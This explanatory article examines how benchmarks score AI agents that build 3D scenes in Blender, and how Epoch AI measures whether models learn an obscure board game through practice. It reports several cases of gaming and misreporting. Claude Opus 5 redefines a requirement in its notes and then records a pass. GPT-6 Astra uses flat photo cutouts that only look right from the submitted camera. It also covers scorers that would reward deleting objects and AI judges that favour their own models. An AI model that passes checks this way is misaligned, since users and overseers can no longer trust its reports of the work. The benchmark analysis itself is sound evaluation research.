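GPT-4o had the lowest loss of the models except on placement, where Gemini 1.5 Flash did. People had their largest advantage over the models in putting objects in the right place and their smallest in lighting. This pattern is more useful than the size of the gap, which is mostly of historical interest because these models are now old.

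Losses from different kinds of task are not comparable, because a change of light alters most of the picture and a moved ball alters a small part. In the table, people had a higher loss on lighting than the best model had on placement, but that doesn't mean people did worse.

Later work still uses these measures. *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) introduced BlenderBench, whose tasks require several connected edits. According to *SimWorlds* (2026), BlenderBench has 27 tasks at three levels of difficulty and still uses photometric loss and N-CLIP. *BlenderFORGE* (2026) uses both measures in testing and in the reward for training a model. Their weaknesses matter more in training, which would reinforce deleting the ball if that scored better than misplacing it. BlenderFORGE also rewards a correct scene state and correct geometry, which should make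 deleting the ball less rewarding.

### Checking the measures against votes

Gao and colleagues tested whether measures of this kind agree with people's judgments. 3DCodeBench covers 212 categories of objects, including crabs, dragonflies, cabinets and bathroom sinks. The model gets either a description or four pictures of an object and writes a Blender script to build it from scratch.

The scorer first checks whether the script runs and produces an object. It then compares the object with a reference using Chamfer distance and several neural networks, including SigLIP-2, a newer model that works much like CLIP. For the picture tasks, the scorer renders the object from four fixed angles and compares each render with the reference from the same angle. It averages the four results because an agent could match the easiest view without getting the overall shape right.

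Gao and colleagues also set up a website where visitors could rotate and compare two models' objects side by side without seeing the models' names. Visitors voted for one object, a tie or "both bad". The researchers used about 3,100 votes to calculate the models' Elo ratings. On this scale, first used for chess players, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Model | Scripts that ran | SigLIP-2 similarity | Chamfer distance | Elo |
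|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.6% | 0.834 | 0.059 | 1,163 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 0.824 | 0.069 | 1,147 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.4% | 0.824 | 0.068 | 1,119 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 0.814 | 0.067 | 1,006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.2% | 0.761 | 0.095 | 799 |

Across 12 models, the correlation between SigLIP-2 similarity and Elo was 0.964, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. Gao and colleagues conclude that the automatic measure can reliably replace expensive human votes.

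That seems right for ranking models by the average quality of their shapes, but the correlation comes from 12 averages, and averaging removes most of the errors on individual objects. In another experiment, five models could rewrite their scripts after seeing renders of their own objects next to the reference pictures, and SigLIP-2 similarity fell slightly for four of them. When Gao and colleagues looked at some of the revisions that had scored lower, several looked better than the old versions. Correcting a chair leg, for example, can change the outline enough to lower the score.

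The votes also leave out some of what a user would care about. Every object appeared in plain grey, so visitors could not judge colour or material, and they saw only objects from scripts that had run. Gemini 3.5 Flash came third even though more than half of its scripts failed. Gao and colleagues also report averages that count a failed script as zero, which are more relevant to someone who needs a chair on the first attempt.

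Most of these failures were easy to repair, and about 90% came from outdated Blender commands. When models could see the error message and retry up to twice, the share of working scripts rose from 69% to 97%. Full coding agents raised the share on the text prompts from 72% to over 99%, but their average Chamfer distance stayed at 0.071. This is weaker evidence against agents than it seems, because they were told to keep working until the script produced an object and had no picture of the target, so they had little reason or means to improve the shape.

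### Letting the agent inspect the target

*3DHarnessBench* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used 100 objects from 3DCodeBench and varied how much of the target the agent could see. The agent got one picture, four pictures, a camera it could move around the object, or full access, which also let it measure the object's parts. It could revise its work in all four settings.

The table shows the results from September 2026. Uni3D is a neural network that does for 3D shapes roughly what CLIP does for pictures. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

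| Agent | Uni3D, one picture | Four pictures | Own camera | Full access | Chamfer distance, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.871 | 0.927 | 0.002 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 0.832 | 0.884 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.823 | 0.879 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.740 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.678 | 0.713 | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.004 |
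| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.008 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.495 | 0.577 | 0.482 | 0.679 | 0.014 |

Six of the seven agents scored close together when given four fixed pictures, but their scores spread out when they could move the camera. Five improved, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3 did worse. Much of the loss came from poor observations. In a test on ten objects, MiniMax M3 almost returned to its four-picture level when software tidied the view before each screenshot. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to inspect little and stop early, and it did better with pictures that Fable 5 had taken.

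Scores for full access need careful interpretation because the agent can measure a table leg instead of judging its length by eye. The target is also in the same Blender file as the agent's own work. The prompt forbids copying it, whereas in the movable-camera setting the software blocks access to the geometry. The Chamfer distances are not comparable with those in 3DCodeBench, because Liu and colleagues try 24 rotations of the object to find the best match and Gao and colleagues try four.

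Liu and colleagues also compare topology, meaning how many separate pieces, holes and enclosed hollows an object has. With one picture, GPT-5.6 Sol made the objects that looked most like the targets, as measured by SigLIP-2 similarity, but it also had the worst topology error of the seven agents. Comparing pictures alone would not have revealed that error.

### Rooms and moving parts

*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond single objects, with 520 cases across five tasks. Agents arrange furniture to match a picture, work out where a camera stood, make doors and drawers open as they do in a video, build a furnished room from nothing, and recreate scenes with several moving objects. Each task is scored out of 100, and the overall score is the average of the five.

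In July 2026, the 11 configurations scored between 38.6 and 50.2. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro came first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 48.9 and GPT 5.4 at 48.7. Because each configuration ran each case only once, those three are too close to rank with confidence.

The doors and drawers show how misleading a precise measure can be. The error for an object is:

MPE = max over moving parts i of { ε_i, (1 − κ_i) × g_i }

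For each part, ε_i is the largest error in its geometry, κ_i is the share of the movement that the agent reproduced, and g_i is the full distance the part should travel. The worst part determines the score, which is 100 points for an error of zero and 0 points for an error of one metre.

Suppose a cabinet has four drawers that should each open by 0.4 metres. An agent that leaves them all shut has an error of 0.4 and gets 60 points. An agent that opens three perfectly but leaves the fourth shut also gets 60. This largely explains why Doubao scored 59.6 after moving only 13 of the 391 parts that should have moved, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 63.7 after moving 255, nearly always in the right direction.

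Furniture arrangement has a version of the missing-ball problem. The scorer pairs each object the agent placed with one in the target scene and averages the distances between their surfaces, but it leaves unpaired objects out of the average. An agent that placed one sofa perfectly and omitted the other four pieces would get full marks. Zhao and colleagues report separate figures that count missing objects, but these don't affect the overall score.

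The scorer is stricter when the agent builds a room from nothing. For each real object, precision P is the share of the agent's surface points that lie close to the real surface, and recall R is the share of real surface points that lie close to the agent's. "Close" means within 5% of the object's diagonal, or 10 centimetres for a sofa with a diagonal of two metres. The object's score is 2PR / (P + R), and a missing object gets zero. The best configuration, GPT 5.4 at its high setting, scored 12.3 out of 100. The three overall leaders each built objects that the scorer could pair with more than 80% of the furniture, but less than a tenth of the furniture had even roughly the right shape and place.

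### When another result would be just as good

A reference makes scoring repeatable and removes the need for a person or an AI judge to assess each result. It also lets testers check that a task is possible, as Gu and colleagues did with their human users. Scoring against a reference works well when the agent can see the target and is told to match it. Some scorers accept more than one arrangement. Two arrangements of lights that produce the same picture have the same photometric loss, and swapping two identical chairs doesn't lower the score in SceneActBench, because the scorer pairs each chair with whichever chair in the target fits.

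Chamfer distance is a much worse fit for the text tasks in 3DCodeBench. In these tasks, the model is told to choose reasonable dimensions, proportions and details where the description doesn't specify them. Chamfer distance then compares the result with one particular object that the model was never shown. A chair with a taller back than the reference scores worse even if it fits the description equally well. Gao and colleagues partly avoid this problem because SigLIP-2 and the voters compare the renders with the description in these tasks.

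Penalties for differences in topology can be even harder to justify. A chair leg pushed slightly into the seat counts as a separate piece, even though it may look identical to one that is joined to the seat. Either would work in a game that only shows the chair from across a room. Open-ended tasks, such as designing a waiting room, have no reference to match, so benchmarks for them use rubrics and AI judges.

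## How is a 3D scene scored when many results would be right?

For a brief such as the waiting room, BlenderWorld uses ratings of overall quality and a list of requirements taken from the brief, so two very different rooms can both score well.

Fang and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2026, with 223 tasks and 2,651 requirements, and tested 13 models on it. In 78 tasks the agent gets only text. The other 145 include pictures or video, which the agent may have to recreate, alter, or use as inspiration for a new design. Of the 223 tasks, 59 come with a specification file that gives dimensions, materials or camera settings.

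### Writing the requirements

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the rubrics. It read each brief with its attachments and turned the instructions into yes-or-no criteria, noting the source of each. A task has 6 to 22 criteria, about 12 on average. Major criteria have a weight of three, secondary ones two and details one, but the weights make little difference because 83% of the criteria are major.

At least two models then reviewed each draft independently. The reviewers included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and people did some of the reviewing too. Reviewers had to support each objection with a counterexample, either a good result that would fail the criterion or a bad one that would pass it. This is a sensible requirement for an open-ended task, where a careless criterion can easily rule out a design that the brief allows.

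Each criterion also specifies the evidence needed to judge it. Pictures are enough for 42% of the criteria. The other 58% require someone to inspect the Blender file, because a picture can't show a table's exact height or whether a lamp is a separate object that the customer can move.

### One submission, from file to score

The agent works in one container (an isolated computing environment) and the evaluation runs in another, so the agent can't see the criteria. When the agent finishes, the software archives its Blender project, pictures, videos and other files. A submission without a Blender project scores zero.

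Another AI agent opens the project and chooses eight new camera views. It knows the brief and the criteria, so it can point the camera at whatever needs checking, such as a hinge or the back of a building. It may change the cameras and rendering settings but not the objects, materials, lighting or animation, and it must not repair any defects.

A visual judge then decides whether the scene meets the criteria about appearance. It receives the eight new views, the agent's submitted pictures, and frames from any video. It also receives descriptions of the pictures, written by a model that was not given the brief. Withholding the brief presumably makes that model less likely to report an object that isn't there just because the customer asked for it.

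A second judge, an agent with Blender tools, checks the criteria about structure. It can use the tools to measure a table leg or list the objects in the file, and it can also look at the pictures. Both judges must mark a criterion as failed if they find no evidence that the submission meets it.

If the new views conflict with the pictures the agent submitted, the submitted pictures take precedence because they are part of what the customer ordered. This rule weakens the protection that the new views provide, since the submitted pictures may be the most flattering views of the scene.

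Finally, the visual judge rates the work from 1 to 10 on eight qualities: fidelity to the requested scene, physical plausibility, style and colour, realism, spatial layout, proportion and scale, lighting and materials, and completeness. A 5 or 6 means the work is acceptable but has clear defects, and a 9 or 10 means it has only trivial flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra chose the camera views and did all the judging.

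The scores for a task are:

S_rubric = 100 × Σ_j w_j y_j / Σ_j w_j

S_dim = 100 × Σ_k d_k / 80

S_fused = 0.5 × S_rubric + 0.5 × S_dim

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and y_j is 1 if the submission passes that criterion and 0 if it fails. The eight quality ratings, d_1 to d_8, add up to at most 80. The benchmark score is the average fused score over all 223 tasks.

Suppose the task is to design a reading room, and the judges reach these decisions (the task and numbers are invented):

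| Criterion | Weight | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armchair, floor lamp and bookcase are recognisable | 3 | Pictures | Pass |
| The lamp lights the armchair | 3 | Pictures | Pass |
| The bookcase is 180 cm tall | 3 | Blender file | Fail (165 cm) |
| The bookcase has five shelves | 3 | Blender file | Pass |
| The walls are pale green | 2 | Pictures | Pass |
| The lamp is a separate object | 1 | Blender file | Pass |

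The room passes criteria worth 12 of the 15 weight points, so its rubric score is 80. If the quality ratings are 8, 6, 8, 6, 7, 7, 6 and 8, they add up to 56 and the dimension score is 70. The fused score is 75.

A bookcase of the right height would have raised the fused score to 85. There is no partial credit, so a bookcase one centimetre too short could lose as many points as a missing one if the criterion allows no tolerance. Some criteria combine several conditions, and the submission has to meet all of them.

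A serious defect lowers the score much less if no criterion mentions it. If the judge lowers the physical plausibility rating from 6 to 2 because the bookcase hovers above the floor, the fused score falls by only 2.5 points. The customer might well consider a hovering bookcase worse than one of the wrong height.

### A high score with something missing

The table shows the four best agents and the lowest-scoring one. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex and the others in Claude Code.

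| Agent | Rubric | Quality ratings | Fused score | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.3 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.9 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.7 | 60.7 | 67.7 | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.0 | 59.4 | 65.7 | 11.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9 | 34.7 | 31.8 | 0.45% |

GPT-6 Astra met most of the requirements on most tasks, but it met all of them on only 94 of the 223 (42.2%). For a customer who would reject a sofa of the wrong size, that percentage matters more than the score of 79.9. Astra missed just one criterion on another 64 tasks, though meeting a single criterion can take a lot of work.

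Even a flawless agent would probably not reach 100% on this stricter measure. If the judges wrongly failed 2% of satisfied criteria and these errors were independent, a perfect submission with 12 criteria would pass only about 78% of the time. Fang and colleagues did not measure this error rate, so it is hard to know how much of the shortfall comes from the agents.

Meeting the requirements and making something good were fairly different abilities. Across 2,899 submissions, the rank correlation between the rubric and dimension scores was 0.63, where 1 would mean that both scores put the submissions in the same order. On art and animation tasks, Astra averaged 89.6 on the rubric but only 64 on quality. On rendering and simulation tasks, its rubric average fell to 70.6, and Opus 5 beat it overall. In one of these tasks, coloured balls were supposed to roll together and leave trails of paint,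 but Astra made the objects and left the canvas blank.

### Three scenes that looked right

Some of the failures that Fang and colleagues describe would be very hard to find from the agent's own picture.

In one task, the agent had to show two people inspecting a soybean field. GPT-6 Astra cut the people out of the reference photograph and put each cutout on a flat rectangle facing the camera, with a separate object for the shadow. From the submitted camera, the result looks like two people in a field, but the people disappear when viewed from the side because the rectangles have no thickness.

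Artists also use flat cutouts, usually for distant trees or crowds, and these are reasonable if the camera never moves. But this scene had to work from other angles. A better photograph on the rectangle would have improved the picture, but the scene still wouldn't have worked from those angles. The judge noticed the "one-sided photographic cards" in this case, even though the rule gives precedence to the submitted pictures.

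Another task called for a forced-perspective picture, a photographer's trick that makes objects that are far apart seem to touch. A person had to lie on the grass with their legs raised so that their shoes lined up with a faraway tower. GPT-5.6 Sol put markers on the scene, calculated where they would appear in the picture, and required the alignment error to be below 0.000001. It met that standard, but the person's body floated visibly above the grass.

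The precision of Sol's check couldn't help, because the check measured positions in the picture rather than in the scene. In a simple camera model, a point x metres to the side, y metres up and z metres away appears in the picture at (x/z, y/z). A shoe at (0.2, 0.4, 2) and a shoe at (0.4, 0.8, 4) both appear at (0.1, 0.2), although the second is twice as far away. Perfect alignment in the picture is therefore compatible with many positions in the scene, including impossible ones. Sol needed to measure the distance from the body to the grass, which is a much easier calculation than the one it did.

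The third scene was supposed to be a Chesterfield sofa with 150 mm wooden legs, plus brass casters. In its written plan, Claude Opus 5 changed this to 150 mm including the casters. It then built 102 mm wooden legs on 48 mm casters, measured 150.0 mm from the floor to the frame, and recorded a pass.

The measurement was correct, but the requirement had changed. The legs were 32% too short, which few people would notice in a picture of a whole sofa. The second judge found the error by measuring the wood in the Blender file and comparing it with the original criterion. An agent that checks its work against its own notes can repeat the same mistake without noticing it.

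### Why one picture is not enough

The camera angle can also change the score a visual judge gives a scene with no tricks in it. In one example from *SceneCritic* (Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026), a judge gave the same piano room 75% from one angle and 55% from another. In the paper's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave different scores when shown the same picture twice.

Sengupta and colleagues instead check the floor plan directly, using typical sizes and arrangements from thousands of existing rooms. On simple rooms, their method agreed with people's preferences 94% of the time, against 59% for the visual judge. On complex rooms, the figures were 83% and 47%. The percentages would fit 17 or 18 comparisons at each level of complexity, so they are probably rough. The judge is also an old model. On open-ended tasks, the checker can mark down a good design because it is unusual.

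In *Code4Scene* (2026), another benchmark for building and editing 3D scenes, the visual judge can answer "unknown" if the pictures don't show enough, and it must have evidence from at least two views before reporting a severe defect in an object's shape. A final round may still require a decision, but the judge then records the remaining uncertainty. BlenderWorld instead counts missing evidence as a failure, so a badly chosen view could make an agent lose marks for something it did correctly.

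More views do not necessarily solve the problem. In *3D-DefectBench*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested visual judges on nine kinds of defect in 3D objects, such as missing parts and misplaced textures. Judges with 14 views did no better than judges with six. BlenderWorld's eight views may therefore be enough for a single object if they show the right places, but a furnished room has many more places where a defect could go unseen.

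### How often the judges agree with people

To test the judges, Fang and colleagues had three people compare each of 150 pairs of submissions, with both submissions in a pair made for the same task. At least two of the three people agreed on a winner or a tie for 147 pairs. GPT-5.6 Terra's fused scores matched the majority's result on 83% of those pairs, compared with 77.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

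In 70 of the pairs, the two submissions' average scores from the three AI judges were less than ten points apart. Terra's agreement with people fell to 68.6% on these close pairs. The percentages correspond to 122 of 147 pairs overall and 48 of the 70 close ones, so Terra agreed with people on 74 of the other 77, or about 96%.

Some of the disagreement may arise because people judge the same scene differently. Fang and colleagues do not report how often their three reviewers agreed with one another. In 3D-DefectBench, even the two 3D artists who wrote the defect definitions agreed only moderately. Their agreement ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 depending on the defect, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This limits how closely any judge could match them, although the best of the 12 models tested still did worse than trained human labellers.

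The yes-or-no criteria, which seem more objective, matched people's preferences less often than the quality ratings did. Terra's scores on the criteria (rubric scores) agreed with the majority on 73.5% of pairs, and its quality ratings (dimension scores) agreed on 79.6%. Ties probably explain part of the gap, because two submissions that meet the same criteria get the same rubric score, which counts as an error whenever people prefer one of them. People choosing between two scenes may also care more about how the scenes look than about criteria such as whether a lamp is a separate object.

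For all three judge models, the fused score matched people's judgments more often than the quality score or the criteria score alone. This supports using both, though not necessarily with equal weight. The weighting hardly affects the ranking. When Fang and colleagues tried five weightings, from quality alone to criteria alone, only two neighbouring models in the middle of the table changed places.

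When the aim is to rank agents, many random mistakes on close pairs cancel out, as with the averages in 3DCodeBench. A judge that consistently favours a certain style or a certain company's models is a bigger problem.

### Hidden facts and a second run of the code

Narrower tasks can also reduce a benchmark's reliance on AI judgment. *VibePrevisBench* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains 242 tasks that require a moving scene instead of a finished design. The agent writes a Blender program that produces a rough grey animation, usually about 40 seconds long, with people, actions, camera movements and cuts. Filmmakers call this previsualisation, and some video-generation models can use it as a guide for realistic footage. Appearance is not scored, which removes much of what makes BlenderWorld's tasks open-ended.

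Each task has a hidden list of facts that should be true of the scene. For the 94 tasks based on a written script, the facts are mostly about relationships and the order of events, such as the courier starting west of the planter and entering the shop by the front door. The agent can choose the exact distances, so many layouts are correct. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol built a scene first, then wrote the script and the list of facts. Two models from other companies read only the script and tried to recover each fact. If neither could, Chen and colleagues reworded or removed the fact, so that agents would not lose marks for something they couldn't work out from the script.

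Tasks based on photographs and videos are closer to BlenderGym's reference matching, because the facts include measured positions. The scorer allows a tolerance for each position.

To score a submission, the software runs the agent's program again from scratch and records where every listed person, object and camera is in each frame. An ordinary program, with no AI judge, then compares the record with the hidden facts. For each group of facts, the score is:

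Q = κ × max(0, (P − R) / (1 − R))

P is the average score on the facts in the group. R is the average the same scene would get if the agent's fixed objects were shuffled at random within each place. κ is the share of facts whose people and objects exist.

Suppose an agent gets 70% on the facts about layout, and a random shuffle would get 40%. The corrected score is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 50%. If a fifth of the facts concern things the agent never made, κ is 0.8 and the score falls to 40%. The random layout would score zero. Leaving out an awkward object lowers the score, whereas deleting the misplaced ball in the photometric-loss example improved it.

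The animation also has to make sense to a viewer. Gemini 4 describes what happens in it without seeing the brief. It then reads the brief and judges only the facts that passed the first check. A place or object gets full marks for recognition only if Gemini named it before reading the brief. The overall score is the average of the two checks.

Two examples show why the benchmark needs both a visual judge and a scene check. In one, the brief called for riders turning at eye level, but the agent filmed them from high above a flat area. The visual judge gave the result 95.5 out of 100, and only the scene check found the error. In the other, a car turned correctly and stayed inside the frame, so it passed the scene check, but it was so far away that a viewer would see only a dot.

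GPT-6 Astra came first here too, with 77.7, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol (76.1), Gemini 4 Argon (75.0) and Claude Opus 5.5 (74.1). On the scene check alone, Astra scored 70.0. At least one of the 11 agents reached 90 on that check in only 35 of the 242 tasks.

In many of their mistakes, the agents produced a common type of shot instead of the requested one. When the reference used a low camera angle, 66% of the agents' shots were at eye level. Only 4% of camera movements that should have circled a subject did so, and about half went sideways instead. Chen and colleagues suspect that unusual shots are rare in the models' training data, but did not test this.

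Looking at the result rarely helped. In 1,377 of the 2,582 runs where an agent commented on its pictures, it said they matched the reference or looked right. Those runs had wrong camera angles about as often as the others. BlenderWorld's figures fit this pattern, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looking at pictures about 31 times per task and GPT-6 Astra only 15. Agents may look more often when a task is going badly, so these comparisons don't prove that looking is useless. But like the sofa example, they suggest that an agent needs to check its work against the original brief, one requirement at a time.

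The scene check is very consistent, but it can be consistently wrong. Chen and colleagues scored 2,786 submissions more than once during development, and each got the same score every time. When they deliberately delayed all the action in a scene by four seconds, the score fell by 9.8 points, as it should. When they lifted everyone one metre into the air, it fell by only 0.8 points, even though checking for floating people is one of the scorer's stated aims. A scene with a figure floating like the one above the grass would lose almost no points.

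### When OpenAI models write the rubric and grade the work

In BlenderWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the criteria and GPT-5.6 Terra judged the submissions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, and Sol, which competed under the criteria it had drafted, came third. Fang and colleagues also used Sol in the pilot tests for finding unclear criteria, so those tests were probably better at finding problems that affected Sol's submissions than problems that affected other models'.

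A model used as a judge may favor its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that give yes-or-no decisions on separate criteria, much as BlenderWorld's do. Even when a computer could verify the right answer, many judges were more likely to pass work that had failed a criterion if the work was their own. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjustment for how generously it scored in general.

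However, BlenderWorld's judge was not one of the models tested, so the relevant question is whether it favours related models. The evidence is mixed. On the same medical conversations and with the same adjustment, GPT-5 scored OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120B about 1.5 points lower than the panel did. Some other judges, such as Google's Gemma models, did favour a related model.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra itself, again on medical answers. In lists of eight, Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Because Terra still ranked its own answers so highly, the low scores probably reflect strictness with all answers rather than extra strictness with its own. So although BlenderWorld uses scores and not ranks, the low scores don't rule out a bias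 there. On average, the eight judges ranked answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did, though that average includes each judge's own answers.

All of this evidence comes from text, where a judge may respond to familiar phrasing. A picture of a sofa contains no phrasing, but the second judge sees the Blender file, where the names and organisation of the objects might be familiar in a similar way. Nobody seems to have tested whether models prefer 3D work by related models.

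Fang and colleagues report two facts that count against a strong bias toward OpenAI's models. Models from Google and Anthropic helped review the criteria, and Terra matched human preferences better than the judges from Google and DeepSeek. But the comparison with human preferences combines all the pairs, so it doesn't show whether Terra's errors tended to benefit OpenAI's models. The published ranking also uses only Terra's scores.

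The best outside evidence comes from VibePrevisBench. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents in 18 ways, using judges from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba and also the scene check alone, and GPT-6 Astra came first every time. Gemini 4 favoured its own family by 1.3 points, but this did not change any agent's place. The scores themselves did vary with the judge. For the same animations, Gemini 4 gave an average of 75.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave 61.1.

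An OpenAI model wrote the scripts for that benchmark too. But Astra also led the scene check on the video tasks, where Gemini models helped establish the facts. On the photo tasks, most of which use measured positions from 3D scans, Claude Opus 5.5 led by four points.

Astra's first place in BlenderWorld is therefore probably not due only to favorable judging, though its 6.9-point lead over Opus 5 could be somewhat too large. The order of GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is less certain because they are only 2.0 points apart. A bias half the size of GPT-5's preference for its own medical answers would be enough to reverse them. Such bias is possible but has not been shown. Rescoring the existing submissions with the Gemini and DeepSeek judges would test for it directly, without requiring any agent to repeat a task.

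## What do game scores show that question scores do not?

An agent benchmark costs far more to run than a set of questions, so it is worth the money only if it measures something that questions miss. The clearest candidate is learning from experience. An ordinary question test doesn't measure this, because the model gets no feedback on its answers and the testers could ask the questions in any order without changing the score. Most agent benchmarks don't measure it either. Snorkel AI, which runs a benchmark called Continual Learning Bench, points out that they treat each task as if the previous one had never happened.

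Games are a convenient way to test whether a model learns from experience, because it can play the same game many times. If its scores rise from one attempt to the next, it has presumably learned something.

### An obscure board game

In the board game Earthborne Rangers, players explore a wilderness, deal with creatures and obstacles, and pursue missions. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how the group turned the game into a test of learning. They wanted a game obscure enough that models were unlikely to have memorised it. It also helped that nearly all of the play happens on cards, so a model that is poor at interpreting images isn't at much of a disadvantage.

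One playthrough covers the first five days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25, and takes an experienced human player two to four hours. The 21 objectives are missions to complete, rewards to unlock and notable events to bring about, and the score is the number achieved.

The agent plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the result is the better of the last two. The agent knows this from the start. It has the rules, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but it has to discover the 21 objectives itself.

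The agent also has a folder for notes. Ten playthroughs are far too long to fit in a model's context window, so compaction happens several times in each one, and notes are the agent's only dependable way to keep specific facts. An agent that learns in its third playthrough how to get past a dangerous creature has to write that down clearly enough to use in the ninth.

### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

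In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs. They still beat models from a year earlier because they started at a higher level, and they probably did better on their first attempts than many human beginners would.

Much of the trouble came from a rule called fatigue. When something in the game harms the player, cards move from the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The deck is therefore health, time and resources all at once. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, the two better models lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5. The published figures for the length of a day fit a simple formula:

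rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

Here f is fatigue per round, 24 is the number of cards in the deck, and 1 is presumably the card a player draws each round. The expert gets 15 rounds, the models 7.7 and random play 5.3. With about half as many rounds as the expert, an agent would have trouble reaching most of the objectives even with a good plan. Epoch AI found that the agents often pursued objectives without first dealing with the causes of their fatigue.

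The models also explored very little. Before each playthrough the player builds a deck, and the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. Counting only the main choices, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 kinds of deck. With eight or more practice games that don't count towards the score, a sensible player would try many kinds. Yet every model used the same kind in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter or a fifth as many kinds as the older Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro once rushed through its last four practice games, ending each day as fast as it could, to get to the games that counted.

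It would be hard to find any of this with a question test, because a model asked whether it should experiment while mistakes have no penalty will almost certainly say yes, whether or not it does so in a game.

The researchers then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so bad notes were not the whole problem. A later guide with explicit steps helped more, so part of the agents' difficulty was turning general advice into moves.

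### The learning score

A high score on the tenth playthrough doesn't prove that the first nine did any good, because a strong model might have scored just as well at once. Epoch AI deals with this by also running the model in a shorter version of the test, with two playthroughs, both scored, and an instruction to do as well as possible immediately. Writing B for the better of two scores:

learning score (model) = B(last two of a ten-playthrough run) − B(both of a separate two-playthrough run)

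Suppose a model reaches 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it. Its learning score is 3.

The learning score is also a better guard against memorised strategy than the raw score. If a new model has seen the game in training, its scores before and after practice should both rise, but the difference between them should not. The learning score is less useful for models that start out strong, because a model that reaches 18 objectives without practice can gain at most three, however well it learns.

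In July the learning scores were indistinguishable from zero, or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives, nearly a quarter of the scale, from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. The July report's title is therefore out of date. The true gains could be larger, since an outside audit argued that the note-taking arrangements hold the models back.

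The raw scores rose too. With GPT-6 Astra, models passed the median human player on average and occasionally matched the best one.

### Fifteen people, ten games each

Those human figures come from an experiment that Epoch AI ran between 15 July and 15 August 2026. Epoch AI recruited 15 people from the developers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out early. Participants were paid $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Reaching 10 objectives earned them a 25% bonus, labelled "better than AI", and reaching 15 raised the bonus to 50%.

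The players used a text interface on the same game engine as the agents, with boxes and some colours to make it easier to use. They had the same information as the agents and were strongly encouraged not to look for help online. They also had ten playthroughs, and only the last two counted, but they could stop early by declaring beforehand that their next two games would count. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

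This baseline is careful by the standards of agent benchmarks (Factorio has nothing like it), but it comes from 13 people who knew the developers or knew someone who did. Their experience with games, including this one, varied. "Above the median human" means above the median of this group, who were neither all beginners nor all experts.

The learning scores are harder to compare than the raw scores. Nobody can make a person forget the game and start again with only two attempts, so the human version uses a single run:

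learning score (person) = B(last two playthroughs) − B(first two playthroughs)

The people knew that their first two games didn't count. Someone who spent those games looking around might reach 5 objectives and then finish with 11, for a learning score of 6. If the same person would have reached 7 by trying hard from the beginning, the method used for models would have given a score of 4. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may inflate the human scores, but says it saw nobody in the records treating the early games as throwaway, and that first attempts at this game tend to be weak anyway. The bias is probably small, but it would still be unwise to read much into a gap of one or two objectives between a person and a model.

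### One powerful card

Astra's first results were much better than those of earlier models, and a good part of the improvement came from its use of a single card. The card lets a player bypass much of what the test was supposed to measure, such as managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of the benchmark's developers, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting the card. Earlier models had also used it, but none had worked out how much it could do.

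In September Epoch AI removed the card from the game and from all the reference material. It wanted the benchmark to measure how well a model learns a complicated game as a whole, not whether it can find "one weird trick". The best model had also been getting a perfect score more than half the time, which left little room to measure improvement in the next model.

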